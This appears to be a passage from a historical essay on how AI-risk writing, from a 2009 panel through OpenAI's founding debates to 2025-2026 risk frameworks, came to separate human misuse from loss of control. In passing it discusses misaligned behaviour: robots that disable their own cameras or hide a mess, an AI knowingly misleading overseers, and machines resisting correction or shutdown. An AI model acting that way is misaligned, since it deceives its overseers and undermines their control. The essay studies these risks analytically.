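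Most of the worries in the article concern nearer-term dangers than superintelligence. The scientists agreed that HAL was a long way off and "generally discounted" the idea of a highly centralised superintelligence. They paid particular attention to criminals, who might use synthetic speech that passes as human or search smartphones for personal information. They also thought robots able to kill autonomously either existed already or soon would. Mitchell told the newspaper that he had arrived thinking Joy and Kurzweil were far off in their predictions. The meeting made him want to speak out, especially about "the vast amounts of data collected about our personal lives".

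The headline thus attributed a worry to the scientists that they mostly attributed to the public, and anyone who read only the headline would have come away with nearly the opposite of the panel's message. The headline had some basis, because Horvitz told the newspaper that computer scientists had to respond to the idea of AI systems running amok. The article also suggests that some research might take place in a high-security laboratory, a precaution missing from the interim report. But Horvitz compared the excitement about superintelligent machines to belief in the Rapture.

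The article opens with examples that blur the two dangers, listing "computer viruses that no one can stop" alongside Predator drones, which people still controlled remotely. A wrongful drone strike is human misuse, while a virus that nobody can get rid of has also escaped its author's control. Neither danger depends on a machine outsmarting people. The scientists compared the hardiest worms and viruses to cockroaches.

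Paul Berg, who had organised the biologists' meeting in 1975, told the newspaper that scientists should talk to the public before opposition hardened, as it had over genetically modified food. This was a sensible reason for the panel to explain itself early, but the panel did not publish its arguments, and people who are told only that experts feel comfortable cannot check whether the experts are right.

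### A study meant to last a century

Horvitz decided that the panel's questions were too large for a single study. In 2014 he persuaded Stanford University to host a programme that would assess AI every five years for a hundred years. *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2014), his memo setting out the programme's scope, lists 18 topics. Horvitz puts "Criminal uses of AI" and "Loss of control of AI systems" under separate headings and no longer sorts the topics into near-term and long-term groups.

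He still writes about criminal uses and loss of control differently. Under criminal uses, he describes programs that might experiment on people to improve their skills before stealing from them, and asks how to thwart such programs in advance. Under loss of control, he first asks whether "such dystopic outcomes" are possible and, if so, how they might arise and what research would make them less likely. He adds that "anxieties need to be addressed even if they are unwarranted". Under two further headings, he asks how the media contribute to fears of superintelligence and whether fear of losing control might slow or stop valuable research, but he proposes no similar study of people's fear of criminals.

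Even so, the memo reopens a question the panel had nearly settled. Horvitz says that studies might calm people by showing that a feared outcome is infeasible, but he also takes the danger seriously enough to say that they might instead lead to policies that make it less likely.

The memo also covers other kinds of misuse. Under the heading on democracy, Horvitz considers systems designed to change people's votes by stealth, which a political campaign might use without breaking any law. Under the heading on warfare, he asks what weapons "all sides" might build under competitive pressure. This is a structural risk, because each side could just be trying to keep up.

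The study's third report came out in November 2026. Smith (2026), in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*, lists its main conclusions. One is that cybersecurity has become a major area of risk for the abuse of AI, and possibly one where "powerful AI systems might cause real-world harms". The 2009 panel had discussed security only as a defence against malicious people. Another conclusion is that risks "once seen as pure science fiction are now emerging". Sheila McIlraith, a member of the 2009 panel, now chairs the committee in charge of the programme, according to the study's website, AI100.

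The panel's predictions about misuse have held up better than its doubts about control. In 2009 its members worried about synthetic speech that could pass for a person's. The 2026 report concludes that AI-generated images, audio and video have ended the assumption that recordings are inherently trustworthy.

### The open letter of 2015

In slides titled *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman later recalled that the warnings in 2009 came from outside AI and seemed too alarmist. Five years later, he says, many AI researchers felt differently, mainly because machines had finally begun to see and hear. He mentions no new argument about control, which suggests that the panel's scepticism had rested largely on how slowly AI was advancing.

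In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, which The Register described as a volunteer-run organisation working to reduce existential risks, published an open letter calling for research on "robust and beneficial" AI. *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), an announcement from CSER, a Cambridge research centre on existential risk, names Horvitz, Boden and Thomas Dietterich among the early signatories. Dietterich had sat on the panel and was by then AAAI's president. Bostrom and Yudkowsky also signed, and the letter eventually gathered more than 8,000 signatures.

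The letter's central demand is that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". This "we" is as vague as Wiener's in 1960, and a dictator could sign the letter without objection. Another of its demands is that AI benefit society, which would exclude a machine that serves a dictator but leaves open who decides what is beneficial.

The research paper attached to the letter is more precise. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, divide the work into short-term and long-term halves and put the same four technical areas in both:

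| Area | Question | Short-term example | Long-term example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Does the system meet its specification? | Checking the software of a self-driving car | Checking a machine that repeatedly modifies itself |
| Validity | Was it the right specification? | A robot vacuum cleaner, told to clean up as much dirt as possible, dumps its dirt and cleans it up again | Getting a machine to learn values too complicated to write down |
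| Security | Can unauthorised people manipulate it? | Detecting intruders and malicious software | Confining a machine that might misbehave |
| Control | If the builders got it wrong, can they fix it? | Handing a vehicle back to its driver | Designing a machine that doesn't resist being switched off |

Control is now a research problem in both the short and the long term. Security mostly means keeping attackers out in the short term, but in the long term it also means defending against attacks "from 'within' a system", that is, by the machine itself. Russell and colleagues thus extend to loss of control a kind of research that the panel had recommended to prevent misuse.

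They also explain why the verification research that the panel had requested would not be enough. A proof about a machine shows that if its surroundings satisfy some assumption φ, its behaviour will satisfy some requirement ψ. Even if the proof is correct, the machine can do harm if φ is false in the real world or ψ is a bad requirement, as it was for the vacuum cleaner. Nobody can prove that ψ is a good requirement without a formal definition of "beneficial", which doesn't exist. Verification is even less help against misuse, because a secret police force could verify that its surveillance system did exactly what the police wanted.

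Russell and colleagues present their paper as a continuation of the panel's work, but they quote the panel selectively. In their section on long-term control, they quote its "overall skepticism about the prospect of an intelligence explosion", then skip with an ellipsis to its request for more research. The omitted words include the panel's scepticism about large-scale loss of control, the subject of that section. They also leave out the panel's advice to tell the public that radical outcomes were unlikely. A reader who knew the panel only from this quotation would think it much more worried than it was.

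Their case for long-term research doesn't depend on the panel's support. They argue that a modest investment is worthwhile if the chance of machines surpassing people at most mental tasks is more than negligible, just as people insure a house that probably won't burn down. They add that experts have been wrong before. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" less than a day before Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction. The story is a reason not to ignore a danger merely because leading scientists feel comfortable, though it doesn't show that superintelligence is likely.

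Misuse by a machine's owners gets less attention. In the short-term half, a section on law and ethics covers whether autonomous weapons would become the tool of choice for "oppressors or terrorists", and how surveillance would affect privacy. Another covers unemployment and inequality. The long-term half has no sections on law, ethics or economics, and does not cover who should own a superintelligence. Russell and Tegmark had divided the subject in the same way in *The Independent*. Their research plan therefore considers oppressors only in the short term, before machines would be powerful enough to help them rule the world.

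## The founding of OpenAI, 2015: one remedy for two dangers

In December 2015, eleven months after the open letter, a group of investors and AI researchers in Silicon Valley founded OpenAI, a non-profit research company. They hoped that spreading AI widely would protect people both from a machine that escaped control and from a malicious person who owned one. Sam Altman, an investor who co-chaired the company with Elon Musk of Tesla and SpaceX, had proposed quite different remedies earlier that year.

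### Altman's two blog posts

In *Machine intelligence, part 1*, Altman called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought other threats, such as an engineered virus, were more certain to happen but less likely to kill everyone. He feared a machine that would wipe people out without malice while pursuing some other goal, much as people kill bacteria when they wash their hands. As a student in Stanford's AI lab, he had learned that programs often achieve the goals people set them in ways nobody predicted. The post recommends Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and, like that book, is mainly about misalignment that leads to loss of control.

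Altman added human misuse in *Machine intelligence, part 2*, where he called for regulation to cover two dangers. One was "malevolent humans", who might use a machine to wreck financial markets or air traffic control. The other was what he called the "accident" case, in which a machine acts unpredictably. Most of his detailed proposals were for accidents. For example, developers past a certain stage would have to work on computers with no network connection, and a self-improving program would need human intervention before each new round of changes. Altman doubted that such rules would prevent anything except honest errors.

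Two of his other suggestions fit badly with what OpenAI later announced. He cited SILEX, a method of enriching uranium, as a precedent for classifying privately developed knowledge that could endanger many lives. He also thought the first superhuman machine would matter most, and that it should have built-in rules to harm nobody, to watch for rival machines without interfering with them, and otherwise to leave the world alone. By December, he was promising to share OpenAI's work and hoping for a great many machines.

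### Many machines instead of one

Altman's emails to Musk suggest why his approach changed. In May 2015 he wrote that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". In June he proposed creating the first general AI and using it for "individual empowerment". A foundation would own the technology and use it for the good of the world. Although the plan was meant to distribute power, five people would decide what was good for the world when it wasn't obvious, and Altman suggested himself, Musk, Bill Gates and two other technology billionaires. The emails later became public through a lawsuit and OpenAI's own posts, and are collected in the *OpenAI Email Archives*.

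In OpenAI's founding announcement (2015), Greg Brockman, its chief technology officer, and Ilya Sutskever, its research director, wrote that AI should be "an extension of individual human wills". Researchers would be free to publish their work, and OpenAI would share any patents with the world. The phrase "an extension of individual human wills" assumes that AI will do what people want. Brockman and Sutskever also mentioned the damage that human-level AI could do "if built or used incorrectly". "Built" covers misalignment and "used" covers misuse, although "incorrectly" suggests a mistake, and a tyrant would misuse AI deliberately.

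OpenAI originally included a limit on sharing in its announcement, writing that AI should be as broadly and evenly distributed "as is possible safely". Conn (2015) reproduced this wording in *OpenAI Announced* on the day of the announcement, and MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted it the next day. The version now on OpenAI's website has only "as possible". A critic who quoted the sentence on 17 December also left out "safely", so the word may have disappeared within a week.

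That critic was the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander. His Slate Star Codex essay *Should AI Be Open?* also quotes an interview that Musk and Altman gave to the journalist Steven Levy. Musk told Levy that there were two schools of thought, one favouring many AIs and the other a few, and that "probably many is good". Altman expected OpenAI's work to surpass human intelligence, but said that everyone, not just Google, would be able to use it.

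Levy then asked whether this would empower him if he were Dr. Evil. Altman replied that most humans are good and together can contain the bad ones. He thought many AIs would likewise stop the occasional bad actor. A single AI a billion times more powerful than anything else would be worse, he said, because nothing could counteract it if it "goes off the rails or if Dr. Evil gets that one thing".

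Levy had asked only about human misuse, and Altman brought up loss of control himself. He distinguished a machine that goes off the rails, which its owner no longer controls, from one that Dr. Evil gets and controls instead. He expected other machines to deal with both dangers. In 1962, Good had argued for the opposite remedy, a single oracle, because several might come into conflict.

### What the remedy depends on

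Many AIs can restrain a bad one only if they are about as capable as it is. Brockman included this condition in a draft answer for a *Wired* fact-checker in March 2016, writing that many agents "with about the same capabilities" could keep any one bad actor in check. The fact-checker had asked about a privately owned AI that might "unleash itself on the world for malicious ends", which blurred the two dangers by leaving unclear whether those ends were the owner's or the machine's.

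Whether the machines stay roughly equal depends on how fast they improve. If capability doubles every *T* months and one owner's machine is *L* months ahead of the rest, it is 2^(*L*/*T*) times as capable as the next best. With a six-month lead and a doubling every year, it is about 1.4 times as capable, and a few rival machines together could probably stop it. If capability doubles every week, the same lead makes it about 67 million times as capable, and no alliance of ordinary machines would help. Sharing research could shorten the lead, but it would not give everyone the same number of computers.

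Altman's comparison with human society depends on the restraining machines obeying their owners. It works for Dr. Evil, because if most people are good and their machines do what they ask, most machines will be used for good. It works less well for a machine that goes out of control, because the good intentions of other owners are no reason to think their machines are sound. If everyone runs copies of the same published program, every copy will have the same flaws.

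Even if attackers and defenders had equally powerful, obedient machines, the defenders might not be able to protect people, because some attacks are easier to launch than to stop. A person who releases an engineered virus needs to succeed only once, and defenders may still need months to make and distribute a vaccine.

### Alexander's reply

Alexander begins his essay with an invented history of nuclear weapons. In the 1920s, a group of wealthy and learned people worry that the first nation to build an atomic bomb will rule the world. They discover a bomb that needs no uranium and that anyone can make from the parts of a Model T engine, but it blows up half the planet unless the builder gets it exactly right. They send instructions to every household so that no country can have a monopoly, and within a week both hemispheres are destroyed. Sharing the bomb, which was meant to prevent misuse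 by one powerful owner, causes a fatal accident.

He then objects that Musk, Altman and Levy talk about who will "use" a superintelligence "as if it were a microwave". If Dr. Evil used one, he writes, the correct response would be to "cry tears of joy and declare victory", because it would mean someone had usable control over the first superintelligence, which is more than people have a right to expect. He notes that even a program as well tested as Google Maps sometimes tells people to drive off a cliff. Google can correct it, but a machine more powerful than its makers might resist correction, just as people would resist aliens who claimed to have created them and wanted to insert a missing gene for eating their children.

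Alexander therefore replaces Dr. Evil with a race between two builders. Dr. Good, whose name is a play on I. J. Good's, understands that a badly designed AI could destroy humanity and will test a machine for as long as necessary. Dr. Amoral just wants to finish first. Testing takes time, so Dr. Amoral would win a fair race. Alexander had hoped that Dr. Good would have the advantage of the best researchers. But if Dr. Good publishes every discovery, Dr. Amoral, or anyone else as careless, can download the plans and switch the machine on while Dr. Good is still testing.

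This story is about an accident that competition makes more likely, not human misuse in the ordinary sense, since Dr. Amoral doesn't want to hurt anyone. Vinge and Bostrom had already described a race like this. Alexander added the claim that publishing research, OpenAI's way of preventing a monopoly, would make the race worse.

Much of his argument depends on the possibility of a *hard takeoff*, a very sudden jump in what AI can do. In his example, an AI is as smart as a cow on 1 January and is building a ring around the sun by 1 February. His evidence from evolution is that it took 20 million years to get from cows with horns to hominids with spears, but only tens of thousands of years to get from spears to nuclear weapons. The last steps may have been easy, such as growing a larger brain, though the size of the birth canal limited that growth. A computer has no such limit, so once researchers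 have found the basic principles, they may only need to add more simulated neurons.

This shows that a small change in a brain can have enormous effects, but evolution is weak evidence about the speed of engineering. AI developers have to raise money and build data centres, which causes delays that evolution didn't face. AI has since passed through many levels of ability over several years, and different companies have stayed close to one another, as Altman's remedy requires. The final steps to superintelligence could still be faster.

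Alexander grants that OpenAI's approach makes sense if progress is slow. People could then adjust many roughly equal machines until they cooperated, and the main question would be who owned them. He also makes a concession about fast progress. If a machine could quickly become stronger than the American military "while still remaining well-behaved", he writes, "then we actually do have to worry about Dr. Evil". But people would then have every reason not to give Dr. Evil their research. His argument covers these combinations of speed and control:

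| | Machines obey their users | Machines are hard to control |
|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | Openness helps, because it prevents a monopoly | Builders probably have time to correct the machines, and openness may then help |
| Fast progress | Openness arms Dr. Evil | Openness helps Dr. Amoral finish before Dr. Good |

Alexander is less persuasive about how bad human misuse would be. He doubts that a company could use AI to dominate everyone, because governments break up monopolies and people can easily copy software. He adds that if Google secretly took over the world, its co-founder Larry Page might be no worse than many existing rulers, and that this would in any case be far less bad than the likely destruction of humanity. But an owner who wanted to exterminate people could order an obedient machine to do it, which would be as bad for the victims as a machine that had escaped control.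 Governments also offer no protection when the owner is a government. Alexander replies in effect that the United States once had the only nuclear weapons and mostly failed to press its advantage. Yet the United States still depended on soldiers and taxpayers, unlike the state with obedient machines that Drexler had feared.

At the end of the essay, Alexander wonders why people who had read Bostrom would found such a company. He suspects that a group of careful researchers acted out of desperation, taking a large risk to get ahead of careless ones. He hopes they have "a process for deciding which results not to share too quickly".

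### "Less open"

In November 2015, Altman told Musk that OpenAI's bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity. The founders had therefore accepted in private that some research should stay secret, although Musk and Altman talked to Levy as though they would share everything.

On 2 January 2016, someone whose name is blacked out in the published emails sent Musk a link to Alexander's essay and warned that open-sourcing AI might increase the risk to the world. Musk forwarded the message to the other founders, and Sutskever answered within an hour. He agreed that the argument held if there was a hard takeoff and a safe AI was harder to build than an unsafe one. In that case, openness would make it easy for "someone unscrupulous" with an overwhelming amount of hardware to build an unsafe AI. He concluded that it would make sense to become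 less open as AI came closer. He wrote that "open" meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science", to which Musk replied "Yup."

Sutskever's answer addressed Alexander's worry about Dr. Amoral but removed the protection against Dr. Evil that Altman had described to Levy. Altman's remedy for misuse had been to have many owners. If a company shares only the benefits of its machine, other people have no machines of their own that could restrain it, and they get only the access the company chooses to give them. Sutskever's version therefore depended on the single owner being trustworthy.

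Sutskever also thought that sharing everything was right in the short term "for recruitment purposes". OpenAI (2024) cut off the quotation just before those words in the main text of *OpenAI and Elon Musk*, its reply to Musk's lawsuit. OpenAI may have kept promising to publish partly because publishing attracted researchers, as well as being a principle. Its official mission for 2016 and 2017, which Fortune (2026) found in its filings, included the wish "to openly share our plans and capabilities along the way". But OpenAI didn't entirely hide its reservations. In his draft for *Wired*, Brockman mentioned that it might be better not to share a dangerous technology immediately, and on an early version of its mission page, OpenAI said it expected "formal processes for keeping technologies private when there are safety concerns".

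Bostrom (2016), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, soon analyzed the dispute more carefully. He separated openness about source code and science from openness about safety methods and goals. He thought openness would probably do more good than harm in the near term, and noted that it helped companies hire talented researchers, who want to show off their work. He was more worried about the period just before superintelligence. Openness might make it less likely that a small group would keep all the benefits, but it could also make the race so close that no team could win if a safety method slowed it down.

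The earlier calculation shows why these effects are hard to separate. A team that is six months ahead can spend nearly six months on tests and still be ahead. If publishing cuts its lead to a week, its machine is less likely to dominate everyone else's, but it has only a week for tests. The close competition that would restrain Dr. Evil also leaves Dr. Good little time to test. Altman had presented openness as protection against both dangers, but Bostrom's argument implies that openness may reduce one while increasing the other.

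Bostrom favoured partial openness, in which outsiders could contribute to a project's safety work and supervise its plans and goals. He observed that it is hard to share only the harmless parts of basic AI research, because the same algorithms have a very wide range of uses. In *Clopen AI*, the AI researcher Viktoriya Krakovna (2016) nevertheless suggested that developers could publish the code that defines a machine's goals and keep secret the code that makes it good at achieving them. The public could then check the goals without being able to build the machine. This works only if people can write the goals as code. If a machine learned its goals from training, its developers might have nothing so readable to publish.

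### "An AGI dictatorship"

By 2017, the founders had concluded that they needed far more computing power than a charity could afford. In July, Sutskever listed "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage" among OpenAI's requirements, although Brockman had recently relied on there being many agents with about the same capabilities. If OpenAI was going to be far ahead of everyone else, it mattered a great deal who would be in charge.

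Musk wanted to run the new for-profit company and initially control it. He said that this would change quickly and that he expected to end up with about a quarter of the influence on a large board. According to notes from an August conversation, Brockman and Sutskever's one non-negotiable demand was that no single person have absolute control of an AGI. On 20 September they wrote to Musk that the proposed structure gave him a path to such control. They reminded him that OpenAI's goal was "to avoid an AGI dictatorship". They shared his fear that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, might create one, so they thought it a bad idea to build "a structure where you could become a dictator if you chose to".

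"AGI dictatorship" could mean rule by a machine or rule by its owner. Musk's 2016 complaint about DeepMind's "one mind to rule the world philosophy" was ambiguous in the same way. The rest of the September letter makes clear that Brockman and Sutskever feared a human dictator. Their concern was concentration of power, and they assumed that whoever controlled the company would control the machine. Musk replied that he had had enough and broke off the negotiations.

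Brockman put loss of control first in January 2018, when he urged Musk to support more work on "the safety/control problem" and wrote, "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies." He was willing to let someone else win rather than have OpenAI destroy the world in a close race. Alexander had ranked the dangers in the same order, but Brockman was more hopeful about control and thought OpenAI was on course to solve safety, at least in broad outline, within three years.

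These emails became public through a bitter dispute, and both sides had reasons to publish the ones that helped them. Musk sued in 2024, complaining that OpenAI had become a "closed-source de facto subsidiary" of Microsoft (Fortune, 2024). OpenAI responded with posts that March and December. In the December post, *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*, it used the "dictatorship" letter to argue that it had turned Musk down on principle (OpenAI, 2024). Court filings added more messages, and jury selection in Musk's case against Altman and Brockman began in late April 2026 (The Machine Herald, 2026). The letter is still good evidence of what Brockman and Sutskever were prepared to tell Musk, because they wrote it in 2017, years before the lawsuit.

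### The Charter and its successor

OpenAI finally gave the two dangers separate remedies in its 2018 Charter. Under the heading "Broadly distributed benefits", it promised not to help anyone use AI to harm humanity or to "unduly concentrate power". Under "Long-term safety", it promised research on making AGI safe and warned of a race that would leave no time for precautions. If another "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing and help it, typically once the project had a better-than-even chance of succeeding within two years. OpenAI also expected safety and security concerns to reduce its ordinary publishing and make sharing safety research more important, which was close to what Bostrom had recommended.

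The promise to stop and help is almost the reverse of the plan Altman had described to Levy. Having fewer competitors would give Dr. Good time to test the machine, but it would also leave fewer rivals able to restrain the remaining project. The outcome would then depend on whether that project was "value-aligned", which OpenAI would judge for itself, case by case.

Altman continued to name both dangers. In February 2023 he wrote that a misaligned superintelligence could do grievous harm to the world, and that "an autocratic regime with a decisive superintelligence lead" could too (quoted in Fortune, 2023). Musk, who was starting a rival company that year, again warned against one company dominating AI.

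In *Our principles*, Altman (April 2026) returned to the ideal of 2015. He wrote that power could belong either to "a small handful of companies using and controlling superintelligence" or to people in a decentralised way, and that OpenAI wanted to put general AI in the hands of as many people as possible. The new principles do not include the promise to stop competing and help another project. Instead, Altman wrote that OpenAI would probably need at times to work with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems before going further. He separately mentioned the need for technical alignment work, but in both of the futures he described, somebody can control the superintelligence.

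## How misuse and loss of control became separate categories, 2016 to 2026

In December 2015, OpenAI's founders offered one remedy for both misuse and loss of control. Over the next three years, AI researchers split the two dangers into separate fields of study, each with a paper that defined its scope.

### Accidents and malicious use

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) wrote only about accidents, which they defined as "unintended and harmful behavior that may emerge from poor design". They supported work on privacy, security, economics and policy, but called accidents "another class of problem". They listed "abuse", the misuse of AI to attack or harm people, as a related problem outside their scope. A footnote distinguishes abuse, such as a criminal training a program to break into websites, from security problems, such as a criminal fooling someone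 else's face-recognition system.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) uses an office-cleaning robot as its main example. Its designers might give it the wrong goal. If they reward it only for moving a box, it may knock over a vase in its path, and if they reward it for seeing no mess, it may switch off its own cameras. They might also know what they want but be unable to check the robot's work often enough. The robot should throw away sweet wrappers and keep lost phones, but it can't ask about every object. Even with the right goal, it might experiment by putting a wet mop in an electrical socket. Most of these failures are misalignment, though the robot with the mop may just be unaware of the danger.

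Amodei and colleagues chose this narrow scope because public discussion of accidents had focused on superintelligence. They thought that focus could lead to "unnecessarily speculative discussions that lack precision", and they wanted problems that researchers could study in existing systems. Their category therefore includes a machine that breaks a vase as well as a runaway superintelligence. It covers accidents whether or not anyone could have stopped the machine, although they noted that people may be unable to correct machines that control things directly.

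In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) took up misuse, which the earlier paper had left out. They distinguished "the intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes" from the "unintended harms" that concerned the safety literature, and chose to study it because nobody had yet analysed it comprehensively. They considered only technology that already existed or was plausible within five years, such as programs that imitate a person's voice, swarms of thousands of tiny drones, and automated surveillance by authoritarian states. They judged harm "from the victim's point of view", so a government that represses its citizens counts as malicious even if it believes it is protecting them.

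Dario Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt worked on both papers, which suggests that the split began as a division of labour rather than a dispute between rival groups. Neither paper claimed to cover everything. Brundage and colleagues excluded harm that arises when groups with no malicious aims compete, such as in a "race to the bottom" on safety. They called such threats "real, important, and urgent" but left them for later.

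### Harm without a culprit

Allan Dafoe, another co-author of the 2018 paper, returned to these threats a year later in *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019). It described dividing AI risks into misuse and accidents as "a prevailing approach", so the formal split had taken hold by early 2019. Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that people using these categories tend to look only at the last step before the harm, either a person misusing a system or a system misbehaving. Policymakers then try to restrain that person or make engineers more careful. Zwetsloot and Dafoe suggested that, after an avalanche, it may be more useful to ask why the slope was so steep than what set off the snow.

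One example is the First World War. Europe's interlocking railway timetables forced governments to decide quickly whether to mobilise their whole armies, and some historians think this helped to start the war. If so, the railways contributed to the war while working as intended. AI could similarly undermine nuclear deterrence, which depends on each side being able to strike back after an attack. If AI made it easier to find hidden missiles and submarines, a country that wanted only to defend itself might feel pressure to strike first in a crisis. A war could then start without any AI system firing a weapon.

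Zwetsloot and Dafoe also argued that such pressures lie behind some apparent accidents. After one of Uber's self-driving cars killed someone in 2018, commentators blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, but engineers had switched off its emergency braking. They feared an oversensitive system would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they felt they had to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the project.

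Zwetsloot and Dafoe look for situations where changing one person's behaviour would barely change the risk. The railways are a better example than the Uber crash, because one stubborn engineer at Uber might have kept the car's automatic braking enabled. "Structural risk" has therefore come to mean both harm with no culprit and pressures that make accidents and misuse more likely. Butler's letter describes harm with no culprit, while the generals and missile companies in Wiener's last book respond to such pressures.

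In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023), the AI researcher David Krueger wanted people to stop using the two terms without caveats when discussing existential risk ("x-risk"). He thought "accident" makes a disaster sound unforeseeable and excuses people who ignored an obvious danger, while "misuse" suggests a supervillain. He expected most of the risk to come from people who would accept some danger to everyone for a large benefit to themselves.

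Several people defended the distinction in the comments. Rohin Shah, who later led Google DeepMind's 2025 paper on AGI safety, pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. He thought "structural" was the word that suggested nobody was in the wrong. Steven Byrnes needed a way to distinguish an AGI that kills everyone because its operators want it to from one that does so against their wishes. He said newcomers kept assuming he meant the first, however often he explained that he meant the second. But he agreed that accident and misuse don't cover everything. If two countries fought a war with AGIs, everyone might die in the crossfire even though both machines had followed orders and neither country was the villain.

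Another commenter, Rob Bensinger, considered someone who tries to become a dictator but fails to align the machine. He classed this as an accident, because the person's aims don't matter if they are "completely unable to achieve that goal". This rule is sensible for a complete failure, but it is harder to apply to the general who conquers a neighbouring country and only then finds that the machine won't accept a ceasefire, since by then he has achieved much of what he wanted.

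### From six types to two headings

In *TASRA*, Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell tried to create a scheme that left nothing out. It is a decision tree, and the first "no" settles the type of any large-scale harm from AI:

| Question about the AI's creators | Type of harm if the answer is no |
|---|---|
| Is one unified group mainly accountable for creating it? | 1. Diffusion of responsibility |
| Did they expect it to have a major effect on society? | 2. "Bigger than expected" |
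| Did they expect it to pose a substantial risk? | 3. "Worse than expected" |
| Did they intend it to harm anyone? | 4. Wilful indifference |
| Were they acting for a government? | 5. Criminal weaponisation (if yes: 6. State weaponisation) |

Critch and Russell chose to sort harms by questions about accountability because the answers suggest where to look for risks and which policies might help. They note that sorting harms by whether they happened on a prime-numbered day of the month would also cover every case, but would be useless.

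The last two types cover human misuse, one of them by governments. Loss of control has no type of its own and can occur in several. In a story that illustrates the first type, companies automate their management to keep up with competitors, until they trade mostly with one another and no longer need people. By the time humans recognise the danger, they depend on these companies for basic needs and can't stop them. Nobody in the story wants this outcome, and no single faulty machine starts it.

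The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), an introduction to the international meeting at Bletchley Park that November, grouped risks under only two headings. "Misuse risks" covered people using AI for purposes such as biological attacks or cyberattacks. "Loss of control risks" covered those posed by very capable AI that people would want "aligned with our values and intentions". This definition describes the systems but barely describes what might go wrong with them. The heading was still narrower than "accident" had been in 2016, which also covered a robot breaking a vase while still under human control.

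The UK government left wider harms, such as misinformation, discrimination and mass automation, to other bodies, including the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Its officials sometimes went beyond the two headings. A government discussion paper added "social harms", and the chair's statement described sudden leaps in AI's abilities as equally pressing.

At the summit, "misuse" mostly meant misuse by criminals and terrorists, perhaps because the participating governments found it easier to agree about those threats than about the threats they posed to one another. The introduction calls for action against misuse "by non-state actors", and *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, a commentary from the American think tank CSIS, describes the discussions in similar terms. A government that used AI to dominate its own citizens or its neighbours, which Wiener had considered the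 main danger in 1954, did not fit easily under either misuse or loss of control.

### Four schemes in current use

In Google DeepMind's 2025 paper, Shah and colleagues distinguish misuse, in which the user has bad intent, from misalignment, in which the AI system does. They add mistakes, in which neither has bad intent, and structural risks. The paper defines structural risks as harms from many people, organisations or AI systems that changing any one of them would not have prevented. This resembles an earlier definition by Dafoe, who is one of the paper's authors. The paper concentrates on misuse and misalignment because Shah and colleagues expect ordinary safety engineering to prevent most severe mistakes, and they think structural risks often require new norms or institutions, which are harder for a developer to provide.

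This scheme divides what was called an accident in 2016 by what the machine knew. If an AI system running a power grid overloads a line because it doesn't know that the line needs repair, it has made a mistake. If it gives its overseers convincing answers that it knows to be wrong, it is misaligned. A cleaning robot that covers up a mess was an example of an accident in 2016, but Shah and colleagues would probably call it misaligned. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reserves the word "accident" for harm that occurs when people or machines don't realise what their decisions will lead to.

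It can be hard to say what a machine knows, and Shah and colleagues use "know" very broadly, counting even an "instinctive" bias that a model picked up in training. They also say their four areas are "not a categorization", because the areas overlap and may not cover everything. The areas are meant to group dangers that call for similar safeguards. When a case involves more than one area, they recommend using the safeguards for each.

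The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by more than 100 experts, divides risks into three categories. *Malicious use* includes crime, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. *Malfunctions* consist of loss of control and reliability problems such as invented facts and faulty code. *Systemic risks* are effects of widespread use on jobs and on people's autonomy. It is odd to classify all loss of control as a malfunction, because a machine that someone designed to undermine human control would be working as intended. None of the report's eight headings for particular risks is about concentration of power.

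The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), companies that follow the code must look for risks that arise from their model's abilities and must always assess four "specified systemic risks": chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; and loss of control.

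Three of these four risks describe what might be done with a model, without specifying whether it would serve a person's purpose or the model's own. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025) notes that the code doesn't link the four risks to particular abilities and tendencies of models, and proposes such links. It traces CBRN risk both to a model's knowledge of such weapons and to its tendency to act destructively or ignore the law. On this reading, the CBRN category covers a terrorist with an obedient model as well as a model that makes a weapon on its own initiative.

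The word "systemic" adds to the confusion. The *International AI Safety Report* classifies loss of control as a malfunction, not a systemic risk, but the EU classifies it as a systemic risk because the AI Act uses the term for risks of large-scale harm. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) describes considerable tension among the code's negotiators over whether the term should mainly cover the most extreme dangers. The final list largely focuses on those dangers and includes little about fundamental rights.

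Companies often classify risks by what a model can do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Microsoft's framework, which tracks three capabilities: CBRN weapons, offensive cyberoperations and advanced autonomy. Microsoft defines the first two by how much a model would help "an actor" who wants to cause harm, so both concern misuse. Advanced autonomy is the ability to complete expert-level tasks alone, including AI research, which could help a criminal or help a machine get out of control. The evaluation gives Microsoft 25 per cent for its coverage of known risks, and says it should either monitor loss of control or explain better why it doesn't. There is a practical case for Microsoft's approach, because a company can test a model's capabilities before release but not its future users' intentions.

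### A cause and an outcome

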